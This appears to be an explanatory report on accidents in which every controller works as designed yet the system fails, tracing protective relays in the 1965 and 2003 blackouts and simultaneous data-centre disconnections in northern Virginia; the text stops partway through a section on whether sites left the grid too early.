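# When every automated controller works and the system still fails: accidents in aviation, power grids and financial trading

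## How correct parts can make a failing whole

An interaction failure is an accident caused by the way working parts affect one another rather than by a broken part. Power grids, financial markets and air traffic are open to such accidents because many controllers act on the same power line, share price or aircraft. A controller is any device, program or person that measures something and acts to keep it at a target or within a limit, such as a thermostat or a pilot holding an altitude. An interaction failure can start when one controller's action changes what another measures.

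Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. An expert panel concluded in its final report that many interacting factors caused the collapse, including gaps in voltage control, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a page from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Researchers now raise the same possibility for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) warn that a group of agents can produce bad results "even when each individual agent behaves as intended". In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) complain that developers test AI systems in isolation.

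### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, sorts accidents into two kinds in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). In a component failure accident, one or more parts stop working properly. In a component interaction accident, her term for an interaction failure, every part may meet its requirements, and the harm comes from how the parts interact.

Her standard case is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief false signals. This noise was normal, and the legs were sound. But the software engineers had learned that such signals meant touchdown, so they had written the software to shut off the descent engines when it received them. The software shut off the engines while the spacecraft was still well above the ground, and it crashed. The designers of the whole spacecraft had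 not worked out how the legs and the engine software would interact.

The case depends on a strict sense of "failure". In engineering, a part fails when it does not perform its intended function, as defined by its requirements. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed. Reliability is the probability that a part keeps meeting its requirements for a given time under given conditions, while safety is the absence of accidents. Leveson argues that a system can have one without the other. Better legs and better-tested software would not have saved the lander, since a more reliable version of the same software would still have shut off the engines.

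Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) also classes the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket as an accident in which every part worked. A navigation unit sent an error message, the steering software processed it as flight data, and the rocket's nozzles received a dangerous command. Her account of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge with the loss of 193 lives, is harder to accept. The loading ramp in that port did not suit the ship, so the crew had lowered the bow by filling the forward ballast tanks. The first officer left the car deck early to keep to the schedule. The captain could not see the bow doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light for them. Leveson argues that the people who planned the ship, the harbour and the timetable each decided "reliably" on the information they had, and she may well be right about them.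 But the man whose job was to close the doors was asleep in his cabin. By her own definition that is a component failure, although interactions also help to explain the accident. Such mixed cases are common enough that any claim that every part worked needs checking part by part.

### Three questions about a correct controller

Leveson also acknowledges that, under her definition, there can be no failure where there are no requirements, because any behaviour is acceptable. Saying that a controller worked as designed therefore means only that it matched a document or what somebody had in mind. If the document or the intention is wrong, a controller can match it perfectly and still behave wrongly.

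We can ask three separate questions about each controller in an accident: whether it did what its designer intended, whether it complied with the rules binding it, such as a grid code, an exchange's rulebook or a flight procedure, and whether it did what the whole system needed. A controller is individually correct if it did what its designer intended, given the input it received. A controller acting on a false altitude reading can therefore be individually correct even though the instrument that supplied the reading is broken.

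The answers to these questions vary independently. The lander's software did what its designers intended and met its written requirements, but the mission needed it to do the opposite. Operators can be unreliable but safe. Leveson notes that they have often prevented accidents by ignoring a procedure that was unsafe in the circumstances, though she adds that their employers punish them for the same unreliability if the gamble goes badly. A yes to the first two questions also does not mean that nobody made a mistake, since somebody wrote the lander's requirements and somebody was responsible for checking them against the behaviour of the legs.

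### Two controllers on one tank

A small calculation shows how two sound controllers can do harm even when every reading is correct and no part is broken. A water tank has a target level, and the error x is the number of centimetres by which the water stands above it. A controller measures x and lowers the level by 1.2x, which means raising it when x is negative. Each correction overshoots slightly, leaving an error −0.2 times the previous one. An error of 1 therefore becomes −0.2, then 0.04, then −0.008, and dies out.

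If a second controller of the same make is connected to the same tank, both measure the same error x at the same moment and subtract 1.2x. Together they subtract 2.4x, which leaves −1.4x. An error of 1 becomes −1.4, then 1.96, then −2.74, and the water swings further from the target at every step.

In general, let k1 and k2 be the multiples of the error that the two controllers subtract. One step changes an error x to (1 − k1 − k2)x, and n steps change it to (1 − k1 − k2)ⁿx. The error shrinks toward zero only if the size of 1 − k1 − k2, ignoring its sign, is below 1, which means k1 + k2 must be between 0 and 2. A single controller can use any multiple in that range, such as 1.2, but when two controllers act together, the sum of their multiples must stay within it.

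| Step | One controller, k = 1.2 | Two at once, k = 1.2 each | Two at once, k = 0.8 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.96 | 0.36 |
| 3 | −0.008 | −2.74 | −0.22 |

Testing the controllers one at a time gives little warning. A controller with k = 0.8 and one with k = 1.2 both remove four-fifths of the error at each step, though the first stops short of the target and the second overshoots it. A tester who timed how fast the water settled would pass both. When two identical controllers act at once, the water still settles if k = 0.8, but the error grows at each step if k = 1.2. With n identical controllers, each k must stay below 2/n, so a setting of 0.3 is safe for six controllers but not for seven.

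Timing matters as much as strength. If the second controller waits until the first has acted and then measures the level again, an error of 1 becomes −0.2 and then 0.04. The level settles even though the settings are the same ones that made the tank fail before. Each controller works correctly in both arrangements. The fault lies in letting both respond in full to the same error, a problem that might not appear in either controller's specification.

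In real equipment, the swings stop growing once a pump reaches full output, a tank overflows or a safety switch cuts in. Many interaction failures take other forms, such as two controllers giving conflicting orders or thousands of identical devices switching off together.

Some evidence suggests that accidents cluster where two controllers act on the same process or where the areas they control meet, an idea that *Engineering a Safer World* takes from the psychologist Jacques Leplat. A steel industry study that Leplat cites found that 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas where activities overlapped, although such areas made up a small part of the total. Before an Airbus A320 crashed at Bangalore, for example, one pilot switched off his flight director, the display that gives steering cues, during the approach and assumed that the other pilot would do the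 same. With both off, the automatic throttle would have held the airspeed. Because one stayed on, selecting a lower altitude put the aircraft into a different descent mode, which contributed to its hitting the ground short of the runway.

### Complexity, coupling and high reliability

The controllers that took turns on the tank could wait, but many systems allow no delay. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, names two conditions that make a system prone to what he calls system accidents. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Signs of it include feedback loops, controls that interact, connections that several parts share, and instruments that give only indirect information. The other is tight coupling, which means that parts are connected so fast and directly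 that a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene. In such a system, the steps cannot wait, their order is fixed, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff.

Perrow describes a dam as tightly coupled but simple, because damage to one part spreads but the cause is easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision. System accidents happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow built this theory on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, where four failures coincided. Three of them had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any of the four on its own. The instrument readings were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by cutting back the emergency cooling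 water, as they had been trained to do.

Perrow's account is close to Leveson's, but the accidents he describes usually start from small failures that combine, whereas hers need no failure at all. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) correct him on this in a footnote to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, pointing out that working parts can also interact unsafely. Perrow's two conditions still apply, because they describe how a problem spreads, whatever started it.

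Perrow thought accidents were inevitable in systems that meet both conditions, but a rival group of researchers disagrees. They study high-reliability organisations, which could fail disastrously but rarely do. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalls that the work began at Berkeley in the mid-1980s with studies of the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. She admits that the field has never agreed on a definition. One early definition counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost every organisation would meet that standard.

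Roberts takes more useful criteria from her colleague Gene Rochlin. A high-reliability organisation may keep operating only while it stays reliable, yet the public also expects a high level of service from it. It cannot easily give up a little safety for a little more capacity. It is reluctant to learn its main task by trial and error, because a single error could end its operations. A high-reliability industry is one whose organisations work under these demands. These researchers studied air traffic control and power grid management, among other cases.

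Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, call high-reliability ideas "virtually nonexistent" in the analysis of financial markets. Trading still belongs beside aviation and power grids because programs send orders without waiting for a person to approve each one, and exchanges log those orders with precise times, so investigators can follow a crash step by step. Drawing on 189 interviews and fieldwork inside a trading firm, Min and Borch also conclude that automated markets are both tightly coupled and complex in Perrow's sense. Unlike a blackout, which is plainly an accident, a sudden fall in prices may be a malfunction or may just be the result of many people changing their minds.

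### How grids, markets and airspace keep their balance

A grid has to hold both its frequency and its voltage steady. Frequency, nominally 60 hertz in the United States and 50 in Europe, depends on the balance between supply and demand across the whole connected network. When customers draw more power than the power stations feed in, the spinning generators make up the difference from their energy of motion, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, they speed up and the frequency rises. Brown (2018), in *Keeping the Lights On*, calls the grid tightly coupled because supply must match demand at every moment, since storage is rarely affordable (batteries have since loosened that a little). Governors on the individual generators respond within seconds. Each corrects only part of the error, so that many of them can share the correction without working against one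 another as the tank controllers did. Automatic generation control, which Reliable Grid's *Grid Glossary* describes as a system that adjusts the output of multiple generators, then brings the frequency back to its target. Voltage, roughly the electrical pressure at a given place, depends largely on reactive power, which does no useful work but maintains the electromagnetic fields that alternating-current equipment needs. A shortage of reactive power lowers the voltage, and a surplus raises it. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on the network, but voltage needs local controllers because reactive power is hard to send over long distances.

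On a stock exchange the shared quantity is the price, which is set through an order book, the exchange's running list of offers to buy and sell. Each entry gives a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. Suppose the buyers' side holds offers for 100 shares at $10.00, 100 at $9.99 and 300 at $9.95. Someone then sends an order to sell 250 shares at whatever price is available. The exchange fills it from the best offer downwards: 100 shares at $10.00, 100 at $9.99 and the last 50 at $9.95. The latest price is now five cents lower, without any news about the company. The same order moves the price further when the book holds fewer offers, and traders can cancel their offers at any time, so the book can thin out just when sellers need it. Other programs read the new price and may act on it at once. A person needs at least about 140 milliseconds to react even to a sudden sound, according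 to the London Review of Books' *How to Make Money in Microseconds*, and bursts of thousands of orders can begin within a single millisecond.

Aviation keeps aircraft apart in layers. In the outermost layer, planners divide the airspace into sectors, reserve parts of it for particular kinds of flight, and limit how aircraft pass between sectors. Perrow observes that air traffic was more tightly coupled before separation rules and narrow routes became feasible. Within a sector, an air traffic controller (also a controller in the general sense) keeps a minimum distance between aircraft, typically five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically when they are cruising under radar. According to Dulac and colleagues, that distance gives people time to correct mistakes before they endanger anyone. If aircraft still get too close, the next layer is an on-board collision-avoidance system,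 TCAS. It calculates the range of nearby aircraft from a radio message's round-trip time and takes altitude from the altimeters. When a collision looks possible, it gives the pilots a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend. The pilots still have to fly the manoeuvre, and the air traffic controller, working from different measurements, may be giving them instructions in the same few seconds.

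## Protective relays that pass an overload along: the blackouts of 1965 and 2003

Governors and voltage controllers hold a grid near its targets, while a protection relay disconnects a power line or a machine when a measurement crosses a set limit. Transmission lines need relays mainly because of short circuits, which occur when a tree, a lightning strike or a fallen wire gives the current an easy path to the ground. The current can wreck equipment, so the relay has to open the line's circuit breakers quickly, sometimes in less than a tenth of a second. The power that the line was carrying then moves to other lines, which have their own relays. In the North American blackouts of 1965 and 2003, relays disconnected one line after another in this way, though many of those lines had no short circuit.

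### How a heavy load can pass for a short circuit

During a short circuit, the current rises and the voltage falls. The distance relay, the most common relay on transmission lines, divides the voltage by the current to get the apparent impedance, in ohms. Because a wire's impedance grows with its length, the apparent impedance is higher when the short circuit is further away. Under ordinary load it is higher still, and the relay does nothing.

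According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), each distance relay is three relays in one. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80 per cent of the line and trips, or disconnects the line, without delay. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little beyond it, after a slight delay that lets a relay closer to the trouble act first. Zone 3 reaches well past the far end and waits one or two seconds, as a backup in case a relay or breaker further along fails to clear a short circuit. To reach that far, zone 3 must trip at a higher impedance than the other zones, and a very heavy load can bring the impedance down to that level.

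A hypothetical 345-kilovolt line normally has about 200,000 volts between each wire and the ground. Its zone 3 relay trips when the measured impedance is 65 ohms or less.

| Condition | Volts | Amperes | Apparent impedance | Zone 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary load | 200,000 | 1,000 | 200 ohms | stays connected |
| Short circuit beyond the far end | 120,000 | 2,000 | 60 ohms | trips |
| Very heavy load, normal voltage | 200,000 | 3,000 | 67 ohms | stays connected |
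| Very heavy load, low voltage | 180,000 | 3,000 | 60 ohms | trips |

The short circuit and the heavy load at low voltage both give 60 ohms, so the relay trips for both. A 10% drop in voltage is enough to bring the heavy load inside the relay's zone.

Real relays also use the timing of the voltage and the current, which both rise and fall many times a second. In a short circuit on a transmission line, the current lags far behind the voltage, while under ordinary load the two are nearly in step. This difference helps relays distinguish a short circuit from a heavy load, but a large flow of reactive power into the line increases the lag, so that a heavy load resembles a short circuit in timing too.

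### Three lines and one load

Suppose three identical lines, each able to carry 100 units, share a load of 240 equally, so each carries 80. One line touches a tree, and its relay disconnects it, as it should. The other two must now carry 120 each. If their relays trip at anything above 100, both lines disconnect, and the customers lose all 240 units even though every relay worked as set. If one of the two lines trips a moment before the other, the last line briefly carries the whole 240.

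When n equal lines share a load L, losing one leaves L/(n − 1) on each of the others. If each line can carry C units, the others can carry the load only if L is no more than (n − 1)C, which is 200 for these three lines. A load between 200 and 300 is safe only while all three lines are in service. Operators try to stay out of that range by following the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to withstand the loss of any single part.

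The relay settings matter too. If the relays trip at 150 instead of 100, the two remaining lines stay in service, carrying 120 each. They are overloaded, but their thick metal conductors heat up slowly, which gives operators time to disconnect customers who are using 40 units.

### The Beck plant, 9 November 1965

The Sir Adam Beck hydroelectric plant, on the Ontario side of the Niagara River, sent power north towards Toronto over five 230-kilovolt lines. In 1956 a breaker failed to open after a short circuit on one of them, and the plant lost all its output. Because of this incident, Ontario Hydro, the plant's owner, modified its backup relays in January 1963 to cover a stuck breaker and short circuits further down the lines. The Federal Power Commission (1965), then the American regulator of interstate electricity, traced the 1965 blackout to this change, which set each relay to trip at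 a flow of about 375 megawatts.

The lines could carry considerably more than the 375 megawatts at which their relays were set to trip. The limit was low because the relays also had to detect faults beyond the next switching point, and it did no harm in 1963, when the lines were carrying much less than that. Flows then grew because breakdowns at a new steam plant at Lakeview left Ontario short of generating capacity, the utility imported more power from the United States, and winter demand was rising. By the evening of 9 November 1965, the average flow on one of the lines had reached 356 megawatts, and the system's operators did not know that its relay would trip at 375.

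At 17:16:11 an ordinary fluctuation raised the flow to the limit, and the relay disconnected the line. The five lines had been carrying about 1,500 megawatts north from the Niagara plants to the Toronto area. Divided evenly among the remaining four, that was 375 megawatts each, which left no room even for normal fluctuations. Those four lines tripped one after another in about two and a half seconds. The sequence followed the same pattern as the three-line example, except that there were five lines and none was close to its physical capacity at the start.

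The 1,500 megawatts surged south and east into New York State. The generators at Niagara fell out of step with the rest of the network, and relays opened the main lines across the state. Within four seconds of the first trip, the region had split into four isolated areas, not counting Maine and part of New Hampshire, which kept their power.

One of those areas, on the American side of Niagara, had far more generation than it needed. Its generators sped up, and automatic governors shut down the steam plants because excessive speed can damage turbine blades. Less than a minute and a half later, the Beck generators tripped as well. The mechanisms that adjusted the flow of water to their turbines had used up their pressurised oil responding to the swings in load. Each shutdown protected a machine from damage, but together they left the area short of power. New York City had too little generation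 from the start. Its utility, Consolidated Edison, had about 1,100 megawatts of spare capacity in running steam plants, but they could not raise their output quickly enough, and the city went dark. The blackout affected some 30 million people, for periods ranging from a few minutes to more than half a day.

The Federal Power Commission considered the cascade avoidable. At another hydroelectric plant, on the St Lawrence River, the designers had arranged for some generators to disconnect automatically if the lines to Canadian customers opened. Five of the plant's sixteen generators did so that evening, and the rest kept supplying nearby factories. At Niagara, nobody had planned for losing all five northern lines at once.

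### Trees, silent alarms and missed calls

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began with more ordinary failures. FirstEnergy, the utility which supplied Cleveland and Akron, Ohio, relied on alarm software to alert its operators when a line tripped or a voltage went out of range. The software stalled shortly after 14:14, but the operators did not notice and took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Two of the company's servers then failed, at 14:41 and 14:54. Its computer staff restarted one at 15:08 but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again.

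FirstEnergy then lost three 345-kilovolt lines in 36 minutes, all of them to trees that had grown too tall.

| Time | Line | Load, as a share of emergency rating |
|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% |
| 15:41:35 | Star–South Canton | 93% |

None of these lines was carrying more than its emergency rating. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force blames the trees rather than the sagging of the lines, although hot lines do sag and each loss put more current on the lines that remained. The relays worked correctly, since each contact was a real short circuit.

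FirstEnergy's operators received several warnings from outside the control room. American Electric Power, a neighbouring utility, telephoned at 14:32 about a brief trip on the Star–South Canton line, but FirstEnergy's operator discounted the report because no alarm had sounded. The nearby Perry nuclear plant called repeatedly about voltage swings. At 15:42 an operator told the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick". Even then, the operators thought the main trouble was on another company's system. The regional coordinator responsible for monitoring FirstEnergy also had faulty tools, and did not learn of the Harding–Chamberlin outage until after the blackout.

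This part of the accident was a long string of component failures in software, maintenance and communication. The task force's modelling suggests that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of customers around Cleveland and Akron at any time before 16:05:57 could have prevented the wider blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for doing so, and its operators did not try to do it by hand.

### Sammis–Star and the lines after it

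Once three large lines were out of service, their power moved to the smaller 138-kilovolt network, where lines began to overload and sag into whatever was beneath them. The Dale–West Canton line stayed in service for about 20 minutes at 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating before it touched a tree at 16:05:55. Much of its load shifted to Sammis–Star, the last 345-kilovolt line into the area from the south-east. Two seconds later Sammis–Star tripped, although it had no short circuit.

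The power industry founded NERC, its reliability body, in response to the 1965 blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) reports that the Sammis–Star line was carrying 2,850 amperes just before it tripped, or 130 per cent of its emergency rating of 2,193. The voltage was low, and the reactive power flow was almost ten times what it had been earlier in the day. Together these brought the apparent impedance inside the relay's zone 3, and the relay, in NERC's words, "operated as it was designed to do". Engineers had set the zone to reach that far so that the relay would detect a short circuit on the far side of a transformer at the Star substation if a breaker there failed.

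Between 16:06:01 and 16:10:38, another thirteen important lines in Ohio and Michigan tripped on zone 3 relays, or on zone 2 relays that engineers had set to behave like them. The lines tripped slowly at first, and for about three minutes after the loss of Sammis–Star the grid settled at a lower voltage after each trip. Then the last routes into northern Ohio from the south and west opened, followed by the lines across Michigan. When the last large line running east along the southern shore of Lake Erie tripped too, power for Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit had to flow around the lake through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from about 300 megawatts to 3,700.

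That surge tripped the lines between Pennsylvania and New York and cut the north-east off from the rest of the eastern grid. The region did not have enough generation to supply itself. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had disconnected. The blackout affected an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, and parts of the United States had no electricity for four days. Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

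The cascade spread most easily through the areas with the fewest lines because, as in the three-line calculation, each surviving line had to take a larger share of the load. It stopped partly because it reached areas where the network was denser or ran at a higher voltage, and partly because the north-east had separated completely from its neighbours and could draw no more power from them.

### How correct were the relays?

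The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that all the zone 3 relays that tripped, and the zone 2 relays set to imitate them, acted according to their settings. So did the relay at Beck. The answer to the first of the three questions is therefore yes if the designer's intention means the setting, but it is less clear if it means the purpose behind the setting. Engineers had installed these relays to catch short circuits that other equipment had missed, and the task force notes that a zone 3 relay should not trip under typical emergency conditions. This report counts the relays as individually correct because they tripped at the measurement their designers had chosen, although that measurement could not always distinguish an overload from a distant short circuit.

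By 2003 many regions of the United States and Canada had already stopped using zone 3 relays on lines of 230 kilovolts and above, because the relays could trip on load alone. Some of the zone 2 settings in Michigan are even harder to defend, because those relays reached more than 200 per cent beyond their lines and had no deliberate delay.

Few binding reliability rules applied in either blackout. In 1965 the Federal Power Commission had no specific responsibility for the reliability of the interstate power supply and had not approved the equipment or practices involved. In 2003 NERC's policies were voluntary. Its investigators found seven violations, all of them by operators and coordinators or in their monitoring tools and procedures. None concerned a relay setting, but NERC had not finished checking compliance with its planning standards when the task force reported.

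The relays at Beck clearly did not do what the whole system needed, since the lines had capacity to spare. Sammis–Star was a closer case, because the line was overloaded and could not have gone on like that indefinitely. However, its emergency rating reflected the limits of substation equipment, so the line was not about to sag into a tree. The task force estimates that without the quick trips each overloaded line might have lasted as long as 20 or 30 minutes before touching something, as Dale–West Canton did. The whole grid might then have held together for 15 minutes to an hour, long enough for somebody to recognise the danger and disconnect customers.

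It is unclear how much that time was worth. FirstEnergy's operators had already let an hour of warnings go by, and more time would have helped only if they knew they needed to act. But by 16:05 they knew that their computers were unreliable and that major lines were out, which they had not known an hour earlier. The official reports are cautious about blaming the relays. The task force says that the relays did not cause the blackout but greatly expanded it and sped it up. NERC looks for causes only before Sammis–Star tripped because, it argues, the equipment then installed could hardly have stopped the cascade afterwards. It lists the effects of zone 3 relays among "other deficiencies". This approach is reasonable for assigning responsibility for the start of the blackout, but less convincing as an explanation of its size, because people could have changed the settings of the installed equipment.

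### A minimum load that a relay must tolerate

NERC responded with a standard on relay loadability, the load that a line can carry before its relays trip. Its board approved the first version, PRC-023-1, on 12 February 2008, and the federal energy regulator, FERC, proposed to approve it in *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2009). A line's owner may choose among thirteen criteria. Under the first, a relay must not trip at or below 150 per cent of the line's highest seasonal rating for the loading period closest to four hours. NERC requires owners to test this at 85 per cent of normal voltage, with the current lagging the voltage by 30 degrees. These conditions allow for the low voltage and reactive power that made the load on Sammis–Star look like a short circuit. The sixth version, PRC-023-6, keeps the same figures.

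The current on Sammis–Star was 2,850 amperes, below 150 per cent of the line's 2,193-ampere rating, which is about 3,290 amperes. A relay that met the criterion would therefore have left the line in service, as long as the voltage at the relay stayed above 85 per cent and the current did not lag by much more than 30 degrees. But that result depends on the rating. FirstEnergy gave the line an emergency rating of 1,310 megavolt-amperes, while its neighbours and the regional coordinators were using 1,076. The same current was about 158 per cent of their rating, so a relay could have tripped without breaching a limit based on it.

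The rule can also weaken backup protection. Suppose the invented line is rated at 2,200 amperes. Its relay must then tolerate 3,300 amperes at 170,000 volts, which gives 51.5 ohms, so the zone 3 limit has to drop from 65 ohms to about 51. The heavy load at 60 ohms no longer trips the line, but neither does the distant short circuit, which also gave 60 ohms. If the breaker nearest the short circuit sticks, this relay will not disconnect the line.

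Engineers can recover some of the lost reach. Because the current lags further behind the voltage in a short circuit than under load, they can shape the zone to exclude heavy loads but still cover distant short circuits. They can also install a communication link that signals breakers at the far end of a line to open when a nearer one fails, which provides some of zone 3's backup protection without a long reach. The standard in effect requires one or the other, since owners must raise the limits on load while maintaining reliable protection against every kind of short circuit. But additional equipment costs money and can itself fail, and a missed short circuit can have serious consequences. Ontario Hydro made its relays so sensitive because a stuck breaker had shut down the whole Beck plant in 1956.

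## Devices with the same settings that disconnect together: data centres in Virginia, 2024 to 2026

The relays of 1965 and 2003 tripped in sequence because each disconnection pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Devices that share a design, a setting or an input can also disconnect at the same moment, without one disconnection causing another. Northern Virginia has had three of these common-mode responses since July 2024. The devices belonged to data centres, which are unusually concentrated there. No blackout followed, but the demand lost grew from about 1,500 megawatts in the first event to about 3,800 in the third.

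### Six dips in 82 seconds

Many short circuits on overhead lines are temporary. A lightning strike can start an arc that goes out as soon as the relay cuts the current. Utilities therefore fit automatic reclosers, which switch a line back on shortly after its relay has disconnected it. If the short circuit is still there, the relay disconnects the line again, and the recloser waits and tries again. After a set number of attempts, it locks out, leaving the line dead until somebody repairs it. Every failed attempt briefly lowers the voltage in the surrounding area, as any short circuit does.

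At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which diverts voltage surges to the ground, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent short circuit. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the line's controls allowed three reclosing attempts at each end. The first attempt was simultaneous at both ends and the later ones were staggered, so the original fault and the failed attempts produced six dips, during which the voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal. The relays cleared all six faults properly.

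| Dip | Cause | Clock time | Length (ms) | Seconds after dip 1 | Seconds after dip 1 if later attempts waited 45 s longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arrester fails | 19:00:23.351 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | First attempt, both ends | 19:00:23.883 | 66 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Second attempt, end A | 19:00:39.211 | 58 | 15.9 | 60.9 |
| 4 | Second attempt, end B | 19:00:44.630 | 50 | 21.3 | 66.3 |
| 5 | Third attempt, end A | 19:01:39.600 | 66 | 76.2 | 121.2 |
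| 6 | Third attempt, end B | 19:01:45.016 | 59 | 81.7 | 126.7 |

The last column is an invented case, explained below.

### Three dips in a minute

Data centres protect their computers with uninterruptible power supplies, which take over as soon as the grid voltage sags. The battery-powered kind normally returns the load to the grid once the voltage recovers. Another kind uses a spinning flywheel to supply power until a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to switch the load back by hand.

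Some sites also had a counter that moves the site to backup power after a set number of dips within a set time, typically three in one minute. The site then stays on backup power until somebody reconnects it. On 10 July the third dip came 15.9 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand then left the grid and did not return for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the reclosing sequence and the counters. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all of it from data centres, and the utility's equipment disconnected none of it.

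The investigators learned about the counters from an industry group, the Data Center Coalition, rather than from the grid's own records. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025), a set of slides for a Texas task force, reports that the load's failure to come back puzzled them until they telephoned the group. According to the slides, the load was lost at roughly 60 connection points, served by 25 to 30 substations, with between 2 and 85 megawatts at each point. The average was about 25 megawatts, a loss that would hardly affect a large grid on its own. If the sites had used a wide range of settings, some would have disconnected at the second dip, others at the fifth and others not at all, but most of the load disconnected together.

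Planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for a loss of demand on this scale. Generation now exceeded demand, so the frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage reached 107 per cent of normal because less power was flowing through the network. Neither rise was dangerous, and operators brought the voltage down by disconnecting capacitor banks, which supply reactive power.

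### What a longer wait would have changed

A small change to the schedule could have kept the counters from acting. A counter set to three dips in a minute acts only if three dips fall within 60 seconds. If engineers had, for example, delayed every attempt after the second dip by 45 seconds, as in the last column of the table, no three dips would have fallen within a minute. Dips 1 to 3 would have taken 60.9 seconds instead of 15.9, and dips 2 to 4 would have taken 65.7 seconds instead of 20.7. Dips 3 to 5 and dips 4 to 6 each took 60.4 seconds in the real event, and the delay would not have changed those intervals.

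The margin is less than half a second and depends on the counter's setting, so a site that counted three dips in 65 seconds would still have disconnected. The delay would also keep an undamaged line out of service for longer whenever a temporary short circuit outlasted the first attempt to reconnect the line. Changing the counter instead of the recloser would also have worked. No minute contained more than four dips, so a site with its counter set to five in a minute would have stayed connected. Either company could have prevented most of the loss, but only if it had known the other's setting.

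### The event of 22 July 2026

The second event, on 17 February 2025, involved about 1,500 megawatts, according to *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* on PJM Inside Lines. That is the news site of PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states. *Practical Guidance and Considerations for Large Load Interconnections* (Thomas, Quint and Baker, 2025) puts northern Virginia's second large disconnection at 1,800 megawatts.

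The third was the largest that PJM has experienced. On 22 July 2026, a conductor on another 230-kilovolt line pulled out of its sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had caused the joint to overheat. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM's findings and a preliminary timeline from Dominion, the utility that owns the line. The line tripped at 07:56:09, reclosed at once and tripped again. Further attempts to reclose it failed 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the first trip. In 2024 the times were 16, 21, 76 and 82 seconds, so the reclosing schedule was evidently the same, although NERC had advised utilities in January 2025 to consider voltage-sensitive customers when setting reclosers.

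A first wave of 2,970 megawatts of load disconnected at 07:56:33, three seconds after the second attempt at the far end of the line. PJM says only that the transfer was probably due to the sites' ride-through, their ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. Neither PJM nor Dominion has named dip counters as the cause. A counter set to three dips in a minute would have reached its limit at 07:56:25, so the timing suggests but does not prove that counters triggered the transfer. This time the customers moved their load back within 30 minutes.

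The first wave of disconnections raised the voltage, and PJM says that the high voltage then caused more data centres to disconnect. Dominion puts this second wave at 1,099 megawatts, at 07:57:40. If PJM is right, the event included reinforcing feedback, in which a response to a change makes the change larger. Capacitor banks then tripped automatically, as they should at high voltage, and operators switched in reactors, which absorb reactive power.

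The two companies' figures do not fully agree. The waves add up to 4,069 megawatts, but the official total is about 3,800. PJM's load fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, a drop of 3,779, and Dominion's fell by 3,869. Some sites may have reconnected before the second wave disconnected, or the companies may have measured different things. The discrepancy in times is more serious, because PJM recorded the low of 96,205 megawatts at 07:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's time for the second wave. That wave came only ten seconds after the last failed reclosing attempt, so the final two dips might have contributed to it. High voltage is a plausible explanation for the second wave, but the published timeline is not enough to confirm it.

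The frequency reached 60.092 hertz, and PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, although its rules allowed thirty. A larger loss is possible. Dominion lists peak demand of about 4,250 megawatts for the data centres in one of the two affected clusters and 2,190 for those in the other, though the two peaks may not occur at the same time.

### Whether the sites left too early

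PJM believes a data centre should stay connected whenever the relays clear a fault normally. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its Operating Committee, said after the July event that the sites were "disconnecting too early". PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026) quotes David Souder, PJM's head of system operations, calling this kind of operation "unsustainable".

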